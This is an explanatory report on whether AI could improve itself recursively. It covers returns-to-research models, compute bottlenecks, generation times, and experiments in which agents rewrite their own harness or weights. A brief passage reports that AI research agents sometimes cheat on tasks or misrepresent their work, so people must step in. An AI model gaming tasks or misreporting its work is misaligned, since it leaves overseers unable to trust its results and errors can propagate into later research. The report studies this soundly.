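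*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this example to warn against reading too much into a curve that shoots upward. The infinite time between failures is a product of the chosen scale. Measured by accuracy, the same agent simply reaches 100% on a certain kind of task. Ord compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from his coordinates and not from the black hole itself.

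Ord makes the same point about the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. The horizon has grown exponentially or faster in recent years. But an infinite horizon would mean only that the system could perfectly complete the sorts of computer task in METR's collection, however long they were. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same sort with far less computing power.

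METR's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, which also puts a practical limit on what it can measure. Success half the time is far from dependable. If an agent fails at a constant rate and completes half of 16-hour tasks, it reaches 99% success only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

Ord points out that a time horizon measures how long a system can work without failing, not how fast it works. Even with an infinite time horizon, each round of improvement could take as long as before.

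### Would better memory or world models make AI consistent?

Better memory would probably improve endurance most. An agent that keeps a reliable list of its promises and remaining tasks is less likely to send an empty folder. The Recuris experiments support this, since most of the system's gains came from keeping track of unfinished goals. Memory would also help where an agent lacks local knowledge. In Epoch's October test, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. A new designer who made that mistake would remember the correction after hearing it once, and better memory could let an agent do the same.

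Memory could also help with repeated attempts if the agent saves a procedure instead of a reminder. An agent that writes a correct script for calculating doses and runs it every time no longer has to redo the arithmetic correctly. This only works for tasks that a script can handle, which excludes judgments such as whether a pet owner sounds worried enough to need a phone call.

Notes would not help a model that doesn't detect the steam above a coffee mug. A better world model might, because a network that learns to predict video has to keep track of separate objects and how they move. But LeCun's kind of world model leaves out unimportant details, which might include the colour of the third letter in a neon sign. World models would be more likely to reduce mistakes about the results of actions, such as not realising that the soup should have got colder.

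Better memory and world models would not obviously improve an agent's judgement of its own work. An agent could remember every project it had done and still prefer its own chart to a better one. It would need feedback from a person or system with better judgement, and a way to generalise from that feedback to new cases.

Both advances could also make some inconsistencies worse. An agent that saves a mistake as a lesson will repeat it consistently. Learning also makes copies of the same model diverge. Two branches of the veterinary clinic might start with identical agents but get different answers to the same question after a year of different notes. Training on new experience can weaken some of a model's older skills, as when SIMA 2 got better at games but worse at mathematics. And an agent that plans with a faulty world model will make related errors throughout the plan, which rechecking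 against the same model would not reveal.

The past year's results also give premise 5 some support. Success on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% across many kinds of freelance work, and the strongest models on Humanity's First Exam also tended to be the most dependable. Progress has therefore spread well beyond code and mathematics. But it spread while memory and continual learning were still open problems, so a breakthrough in either can't explain it. The remaining failures are mostly in visual perception and open-ended judgement, where progress has spread least. Ord suggests this is to be expected because much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, and performance may level off where no program can mark the answers. Even a system with unlimited computing power might then fall short of people in some fields.

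Recursive self-improvement doesn't require consistent performance. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding a faster training algorithm each time it tries, and a program can test the results. In 100 independent tries it will almost certainly find at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ is 99.4%), and the failures use only computing time. The same success rate would be unacceptable for a vet writing prescriptions. AI could therefore keep getting better at AI research, where one success can make up for many failures, while remaining unreliable at much other work, where each failure matters. Chan and colleagues consider it possible that AI will become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally.

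Even in AI research, though, inconsistency does little harm only when someone can spot the failures. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment ran without crashing but produced a false finding that no automatic test would have flagged. Chan and colleagues add that research agents sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people have to step in. An error of this kind does more harm than one failed attempt because later experiments may build on it.

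## The mathematical conditions for self-sustaining improvement

Premise 4 holds only if each gain in AI research brings the next one sooner. Better AI supplies more research labour, but it also uses up the easiest ideas, and progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger. Economists compare these effects with a standard equation. Since 2025 several researchers have used it to estimate whether there could be a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

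### How research turns into progress

According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software. If researchers find a way to do the same work with half as many chips, A doubles. R is the amount of research, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

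The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort, since two teams working at the same time may try the same idea. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ / A^β

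If β is 1 and the amount of research stays the same, the growth rate halves every time the software doubles. Removing duplicated text from training data, for example, is an easy gain that developers can make only once (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Outside AI, steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has also required more and more research, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

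AI differs from agriculture because better software can itself do research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If AI does all the research, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

Researchers usually express the condition for self-sustaining improvement in terms of the returns parameter, r = λ/β. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

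### Forethought's estimates

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the threshold with a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Each later doubling takes more papers than the last because the easy ideas are gone.

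| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling is 3 times as hard | Months | Papers needed if each doubling is 1.5 times as hard | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But the number of AI researchers doubles with each doubling of software, so progress slows only if the work needed for the next doubling more than doubles. r is about 0.63 when the work triples and about 1.7 when it grows by half. In the second case, the times in the last column add up to eight months even if the doublings go on forever. In practice, physical limits would reduce r before software became infinitely good, though perhaps only after enormous progress.

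Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research workforce has grown. Forethought reports estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for chess programs, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. These figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run, so Forethought raised its overall guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because past software progress came while researchers were also getting more chips for experiments.

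Both adjustments are matters of judgement, and the final range includes the threshold. An r below 1 could still bring rapid change. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows with each doubling, but the software is 32 times as good after ten months.

These calculations treat an improvement in AI as equivalent to an increase in the amount of AI labour. Ord points out that they therefore describe an explosion in the supply of labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence. Tadepalli objects on similar grounds, using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If quantity can always replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

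### Capability and efficiency must both grow

Tadepalli, who builds economic models at the research organisation GovAI, therefore divides AI research into many tasks, such as writing code, checking data and choosing what to try next. Capability, α, is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency, ν, is how much work AI gets done per unit of computing power on those tasks. These definitions are slightly unusual because doing the same task better counts as a gain in efficiency rather than capability.

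The tasks are complements, so a laboratory can't make up for a shortage of one by doing more of another. Ten thousand well-written training programs are of little use if nobody has decided which to run. A number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far one task can replace another, with 0 meaning not at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61, from an existing economic model of automation.

Both quantities depend on the level of AI technology, A:

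1 − α = A^(−μ)

ν = c A^η

A larger μ means that the share of tasks left to people shrinks faster as AI improves, and a larger η means that AI gets cheaper to run faster. Putting these into Jones's equation gives one returns parameter for each:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

With chips and human staff held fixed, an explosion occurs only if both values are above 1. In the long run, the smaller value determines how progress changes.

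If efficiency alone grows fast enough, AI does its own tasks with fewer and fewer resources, but the overall pace is limited by how fast people do theirs. Economists have seen this in whole economies, where the sectors that improve slowly come to make up most of the total cost.

If capability grows fast enough but efficiency doesn't, AI learns to do more tasks, but a laboratory has to spread the same chips over all of them. Suppose the laboratory employs 100 researchers and its chips can do the work of 100 more. Its output can't exceed the work of 200 researchers, however many tasks AI learns. Efficiency gains raise that limit by letting the same chips do the work of more researchers, much as population growth gives a country more workers.

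Tadepalli estimated the efficiency returns by comparing two growth rates. The efficiency of AI software has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The model uses logarithmic growth rates, so the ratio is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. About 46% of that growth comes from better software and the rest from more computing power. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. That gives capability returns of 3.45.

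| | Main estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49% of them, both conditions hold and an explosion occurs. This share depends on the input ranges, chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it isn't the probability of an explosion.

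Efficiency was the smaller of the two in 80% of simulations, so it looks like the tighter limit. It also has the worst data, with estimates of efficiency growth ranging from about 9% to more than 200% a year. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The central estimate of 1.07 is close to the 1.2 that *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used for the returns to software research, but both have wide ranges that include 1.

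The capability figure is less reliable than it looks because it assumes that AI research consists of tasks like METR's, only longer, and that AI will keep progressing to these longer tasks. If some research tasks require an ability that METR's tasks don't test, such as continual learning, the share of research left to people could stop shrinking even as the time horizon keeps growing.

The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments. It treats AI with better research judgement than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and it assumes that humans always do some of the tasks. It describes only when AI labour can replace human labour in research, so other limits could still stop self-improvement.

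### If memory or world models remain a gap

Tadepalli's model can also be applied to memory and world models, though Tadepalli does not discuss them. Suppose AI never becomes able to learn from months of experience, and a fixed share of research tasks requires that ability. One such task might be deciding whether to continue a project after six months of failures that nobody fully documented. People would always have to do that share of the work.

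Tadepalli proved that research output then has a ceiling, even if AI labour is unlimited. If L is what the human researchers would produce by themselves, the ceiling is

L × (share left to people)^(−1/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.61, the exponent is about −2.56. The table also shows results for the lowest and highest values of σ that Tadepalli considered.

| Share of tasks left to people | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 | Ceiling if σ = 0.83 |
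|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times human output | 6 times | 59 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 62 times | about 13,000 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 366 times | about 760,000 times |

When σ is 0 and AI takes over 80% of the tasks, the ceiling is fivefold, because people can spend all their time on the other 20% and so do five times as much of it. When σ is higher, the laboratory can also make up for some of the missing human work with extra AI work, which raises the ceiling a great deal. The figure of 62 is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of σ, and nobody has measured σ directly for AI research.

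A laboratory would also need a lot of AI labour to get near the ceiling. If people still do 20% of tasks and σ is 0.61, AI labour equivalent to ten times the human staff raises output to about 10 times what the staff would produce alone. With AI labour equivalent to a hundred times the staff, output rises to about 32 times that baseline, and with a thousand times, to 52.

A lasting gap therefore rules out endless acceleration but still allows a very large speed-up. Suppose a laboratory's human staff could double the quality of its software in six months, λ and β are both 1, and AI immediately raises research output to the ceiling of 62. In the next six months the laboratory would do as much research as its staff could have done in 31 years, and its software would become 63 times as good. After that, ideas would be much harder to find and research output could rise no further, so another 63-fold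 improvement would take more than 31 years.

A late breakthrough could be worth a lot, because the ceiling rises about sixfold each time the share left to people halves. If continual learning reduced that share from 20% to 10%, a laboratory with plenty of AI labour could go from 62 times human output toward 366 times. A laboratory with little AI labour would gain little, because chips would limit its output. Premise 3 therefore holds here in its "more valuable" version, since closing the remaining gaps is worth more as AI labour becomes cheaper.

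If a gap closes slowly instead of staying open, there is no fixed ceiling, but capability returns stay above 1 only if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. World models could affect either condition. A system that predicts which experiments will succeed might take over that task from people, which is a gain in capability, or do it better than an earlier system, which is a gain in efficiency.

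### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask more directly how much each improvement in AI adds to research. They measure AI with Epoch AI's index of test results, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. For progress to sustain itself, the product of three numbers must exceed 1: the returns to research, the extra research effort from each point on the index, and the number of points gained from better algorithms.

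They estimate the returns to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and the gain from better algorithms at about 6.5. For improvement to sustain itself, each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, because 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point has been worth about 9% since early 2025, based on reported speed-ups at Anthropic, which are probably too high. By this measure the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the later points have probably been worth more than the earlier ones.

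This is compatible with Tadepalli's result. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what AI has contributed to research so far, while people still did many of the tasks. Tadepalli asks whether progress would accelerate if the trends in capability and efficiency continued. A loop could be below the threshold today and still pass it later if those trends continue.

Self-improvement could also pass the threshold only for a while. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that process might accelerate for some time. But even if AI reduced its computing needs to zero, training would still require half the original computing power, all of it for the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and think it likely, because AI will be better at improving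 some parts of training than others.

They also separate the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for the loop to continue, so premise 4 could be true and premise 5 false. The gains might still spread to broad capabilities. A narrow system optimizing for test scores could discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and updates a model's weights during use. The loop would then have produced the missing breakthrough in continual learning, as Amodei's order of events allows.

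All these estimates assume a fixed supply of chips. But better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, so total progress could accelerate even if software progress alone would not. This feedback loop is slower because it depends on factories and power stations.

### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but real improvement comes in rounds. A laboratory finds a better method, trains a model with it, and only then has a better AI researcher. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the length of a round, called the generation time, determines whether progress can approach infinity at a particular date (a mathematical singularity).

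Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher who published on this subject in 1985. Suppose AI does the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and the speed of computers goes to infinity at the end of them.

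If no round can take less than three months, perhaps because training a model takes that long, the first five rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months. After four years, computers have doubled in speed five times and are 32 times as fast as at the start. In Solomonoff's example, they are infinitely fast by then. With the three-month minimum, their speed continues to double every three months, which is very fast exponential growth.

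Ord's theorem gives the general rule. A singularity occurs if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
2. The gains add up without limit.

For a singularity, the generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time for all rounds is finite. If successive rounds take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Larger gains per round can't make up for this. If a round can't take less than three months, there will be at most 40 rounds in a decade, and 40 finite gains have a finite total.

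Finite gains can still be enormous. Suppose each round raises a system's capability by the square of its current level. If improvement were continuous, capability would reach infinity in finite time. In discrete rounds, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, which is much faster than exponential growth but never becomes a singularity. Ord considers this kind of growth, or a fast exponential, more realistic than a singularity because people or AI are very unlikely to be able to shorten every round indefinitely.

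A round of self-improvement can take only seconds when an agent rewrites its own harness, but Ord expects such improvements to run out soon unless the model itself changes. Pretraining a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Forethought argues that laboratories could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could make its model ten times as large and still finish in a third of the time.

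Continual learning could greatly shorten the generation time for part of the loop, regardless of the share of tasks AI can do. If a model could absorb new findings into its weights every day, those findings would not have to wait for the next training run. A new network design would probably still require training a new model from scratch.

Ord warns that a few years of measurements can't settle whether an explosion is under way, because the conditions concern the whole future of the process. Returns above 1 today are evidence for an explosion, but they could fall next year.

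### When small gains multiply

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts delay and increasing difficulty into one model. It resembles the way epidemiologists describe a disease, which spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average. Burtsev's reproduction number measures whether a small gain in AI produces a larger or smaller gain in the next round:

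reproduction number = χa / h

The reproduction number is χa/h, where a is how much a gain in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system, and h is how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose a new model could make research 10% more productive, but half the benefit is lost because people can't review its proposals fast enough. Suppose also that progress becomes 4% harder because the new model has used up some good ideas. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 10/4, or 1.25, so small gains multiply. If only 30% of the benefit reached the next system, the number would be 0.75 and the gains would die away.

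Better memory could increase χ, for instance if it stopped agents from repeating experiments that earlier agents had already tried. Burtsev does not estimate the effect of any particular advance, so this is again an application of the model.

Delay limits how fast the gains can multiply. However many researchers and chips a laboratory has, a small advantage can grow in each development cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 1.25 and a six-month cycle, the advantage takes at least 19 months to double. More chips would speed up overall progress, but in Burtsev's basic model they don't change the reproduction number. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that AI is amplifying its own improvement, and a process that has just passed the threshold may be too slow for anyone to notice.

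The number also tends to fall as a field runs out of ideas. Burtsev shows that if an approach to AI has an upper limit, the difficulty of the problems eventually grows faster than AI's ability to help with them, and the amplification ends. A new approach could start it again.

Several laboratories can together pass the threshold for self-sustaining improvement even if none does so alone. Suppose that a gain at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 of a further gain there and, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs, 0.4 at the other. The reproduction number is 0.7 for each laboratory alone but 1.1 for the two together, so a regulator who checked each company separately would miss that they had jointly passed the threshold of 1.

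### The dispute over computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which require chips. If AI labour grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. This is the most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion, and Tadepalli's model leaves it out.

Whether AI improvement can sustain itself depends on whether cognitive labor can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper while wages rose. If laboratories respond to cheaper computing by using much more of it per employee, labor and computing are substitutes. Plenty of one can make up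 for a shortage of the other only if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers from the same data. When they counted total computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so AI labour could replace chips and an explosion would be possible. But experiments may have to grow along with the largest models. When they instead counted how many experiments of that size a laboratory could run, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that estimate, more AI labour without more large experiments would add nothing. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

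Both figures are uncertain because the study has only 27 data points, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would not affect the figures if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

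Even a moderate dependence on computing power could stop an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* assumes that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third. Doubling labour while holding computing power fixed would then raise output by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). The effective returns would fall about threefold, to below the threshold of 1 needed for an explosion.

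Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to researchers at Epoch AI, who had borrowed a figure for how well labour replaces machinery in American manufacturing. Applied to AI research, that figure would limit progress to about six times its present speed, even with unlimited AI labour. Other estimates from the wider economy give limits between two and 100 times the present speed.

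Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. A washing-machine factory can't learn much by making tiny washing machines, but AI researchers can test ideas on small models first, stop bad experiments early, and design better ones. More efficient algorithms also let them run more experiments on the same chips. And the economic estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Forethought thinks the limit on the speed of progress is most likely at least 30 times the present speed, and there may be no limit. It puts the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10% to 40%, defining an explosion as progress within a year equivalent to 100,000 times as much training compute, without new hardware.

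Forethought's best evidence that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on experiments at the largest scale comes from the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so researchers could run fewer experiments at that size. Progress should have slowed if such experiments were essential, but algorithms kept improving.

But much of that progress may have depended on larger training runs. Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefits depend on the size of the training run. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) examined whether rapid advances in algorithms alone could produce an explosion in capabilities, and found that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to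 discover and test.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two possible readings of this evidence. Good algorithms may need large training runs, in which case progress would stall with a fixed stock of chips. Or researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would look for algorithms that don't need large runs, but nobody knows how many of those there are to find.

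A world model of AI research, which forecasts the results of experiments, would help researchers use reasoning in place of computing power. Past data can't show how much it would help. Whitfill and Wu assumed that people did all the research in the years they studied, so their estimates describe how well human researchers managed with fewer experiments. AI systems doing research might manage better or worse.

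## What existing self-improvement loops have shown

Researchers have built agents that rewrite their own software, and one group has had a model edit its own weights. AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones. Developers often call such systems recursive, but a gain supports premise 4 only if it passes four tests:

1. The system keeps the gain after the task is over.
2. The gain carries over to tasks that played no part in producing it.
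3. The gain makes the next round of improvement more productive.
4. The gain is larger than simple repetition would have achieved with the same computing power.

Suppose an agent that repairs software spends a night rewriting its own code and then solves 80 of 100 practice tasks instead of 60. The new code may suit only those 100 tasks. It may also make the agent better at repairing software but no better at rewriting itself, in which case a second night would improve it no more than the first. And the old agent might have done at least as well with a second attempt at each task it failed. If its attempts were independent and a program could tell which had worked, it would solve 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 84%, of the tasks.

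Developers can easily overlook how one round of self-improvement affects the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats this effect as the defining question for recursive self-improvement.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are rarely practical. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) replaced proof with trial and error. It keeps an archive of coding agents, chooses one partly by its test scores, has that agent modify its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. The language model inside the agent stays the same, so any improvement is in the code around the model.

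*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares the researchers' own system, ELITE, with a rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine using a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both started from the same agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine chose its rewrites by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software engineering problems. The researchers then tested the finished agents on those 60 tasks and on two other collections that neither system had used.

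| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its gains, but they mostly didn't carry over. It solved 16 more of the 60 tasks it had practised on than the starting agent did, but performed slightly worse than that agent on the other two collections of tasks. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, it gained six points on SWE-bench Verified and nothing on Polyglot.

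ELITE improves itself without access to benchmark tasks. In each round, it looks for weaknesses in its own code and proposes seven changes. It builds each change into a separate copy of itself, reads all seven versions, and writes a new agent that combines the changes that fit together. A program checks that the new agent runs, but nobody measures its performance until the whole process ends. ELITE's gains carried over better, perhaps because it had no particular tasks to adapt to. In a single run, a variant that tested the seven copies and kept the highest scorer reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than ELITE on the other two collections.

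In one case that Ren and colleagues examined, ELITE combined a change that let the agent read a command's complete output with one that told it whether the command had failed. These changes gave the agent better information about what had just happened, but didn't improve its long-term memory or add a model for predicting what would happen next.

The comparison with simple repetition is less clear. A version that tried one change per round averaged 69.9% across the three collections, compared with 76.1% for ELITE, but it used less computing power. All these scores measure how well an agent repairs software, which is only an indirect guide to how well it improves agents.

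### Does an improved agent make a better improver?

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed that problem with AIDE², a system that practises on AI research itself. It has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code, such as a program that trains a model, and tries to improve its score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. Every version of the research agent gets the same dollar budget for each task, and a new version replaces the old one only if its solutions do better on data it has not seen.

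AIDE² ran by itself for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites, of which it accepted seven. The research agent's average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The best human-built agent from Weco AI, the company behind the project, scored 0.749 after two years of development. The final AIDE² agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks. One benchmark was to make a weather-forecasting program more accurate, a kind of problem absent from the practice tasks.

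Memory contributed to this gain, partly because the agent learned to keep less of its history. The original agent put the full history of its attempts into every prompt, while the final one reads a short summary. If at least 15% of its attempts have crashed, it also gets a reminder of up to three recurring error messages. Its prompts became seven to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, so a fixed budget could cover more attempts. The final agent also divides its effort among five strategies instead of always refining its best solution so far. Srikanth and colleagues do not know which changes mattered most.

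They then ran what they call an ignition test to find out whether an improved agent is better at improving agents. They put the version that AIDE² had accepted at step 47 in charge of the outer loop, where it rewrote a copy of itself for 50 steps. For comparison, the human-built agent rewrote an identical copy for the same number of steps. The researchers ran each condition three times. The test closely resembles the comparison of old and new improvers that *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes for robots.

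The copies ended with almost the same average score, 0.780 under the self-improved agent and 0.782 under the human-built one. The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the other, but the runs varied too much to tell whether it was a faster improver. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive.

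The ignition test may also have had little room to show a difference in final results between the two improvers. The original eight-day run ended at 0.778 too, so three sets of experiments finished within half a percentage point of one another. All three used the same small model, Gemini 3 Flash, inside the research agent, and that model may not be able to score much higher than 0.78 on these tasks with any harness.

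### What self-improvement costs

AIDE² gave each research agent a fixed budget, but searching for better agents also cost money. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this extra cost for several methods that improve an agent while it works. The agents attempted 105 programming tasks from seven software projects and 89 command-line tasks. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it, and counted the tokens used for both working and learning.

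They also included a very simple method in which the model reads excerpts from its recent failures after every four tasks and revises a single note of at most 2,048 tokens. The model sees this note during later tasks but never tests whether the new version is better than the old one. The table combines the results for two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

| Method | What changes | Average accuracy | Total tokens, in billions |
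|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | 54.5% | 0.93 |
| Simple note | One short note | 59.2% | 0.95 |
| ReasoningBank | A store of lessons that the agent searches | 53.6% | 1.00 |
| Meta-Harness | The agent's control code | 57.1% | 2.55 |
| RRSI | The agent's harness | 54.9% | 2.73 |
| EvoSkill | A set of skills | 55.4% | 3.04 |

The simple note, which was one short page, had the best average accuracy and used hardly more tokens than no learning at all. Memory therefore helped here, but the more elaborate ReasoningBank did slightly worse than no memory. The three methods that used the most tokens used most of the extra ones on verification, which means running the agent again on old tasks to see whether a change had helped. In one series of 89 tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest its existing versions and 182 million to do the tasks.

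Each method went through each series of tasks only once, so small differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The series were also short, which puts methods that use many tokens at the start at a disadvantage. In one series, the agents that Meta-Harness produced needed about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the agent with the simple note, but producing them took 578 million tokens. If that saving continued and the agents were not updated further, it would take about 1,700 tasks to offset the tokens used to produce them. That is far more tasks than this experiment could include, but very few for a company whose agents do millions, so large AI companies may find token-intensive self-improvement worthwhile even when a single user would not.

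Zhang and colleagues did not test repeated attempts at the same task, so their results don't show whether learning beats simple repetition. It may not, since extra attempts produced nearly all of the improvement on command-line tasks for Recuris, an agent that revises only its memory.

### A model that edits its own weights

A harness can make better use of a model without changing the model's own abilities. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edit its own weights. Ordinary training calculates how to adjust each weight. The researchers blocked that calculation, so the model had to work out which weights to change. It received its graded answers to practice math problems and could run programs that read and replaced its weights. It could also run itself 20 times in a session, for instance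 to compare an edited copy with the original.

The model's main fault was often failing to finish its answers. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached its 16,384-token limit. Its best edit raised one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens, and accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems the model had not seen while editing. In these layers, the setting affects how quickly the influence of earlier text fades, so the edit may have helped by changing the model's short-term memory.

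This gain lasts because it is in the weights, and it carries over to new mathematics problems. But it probably comes more from finishing answers than from reasoning better. In a session with a 4,096-token limit, 96% of the answers the model finished were already correct. A simpler remedy, such as a program that interrupts repeated sentences, might recover some of the same answers.

The project ran eight such sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five and submitted one in three, and each submitted edit did better than the last. Every session began with the original weights, so an improved version of the model never made an edit, and each new edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. The sessions were therefore closer to repeated attempts at the same job than to rounds of recursion, though the results look like steady self-improvement. The researchers could test for recursion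 by giving the edited model the next session and seeing whether it finds better edits than the original does.

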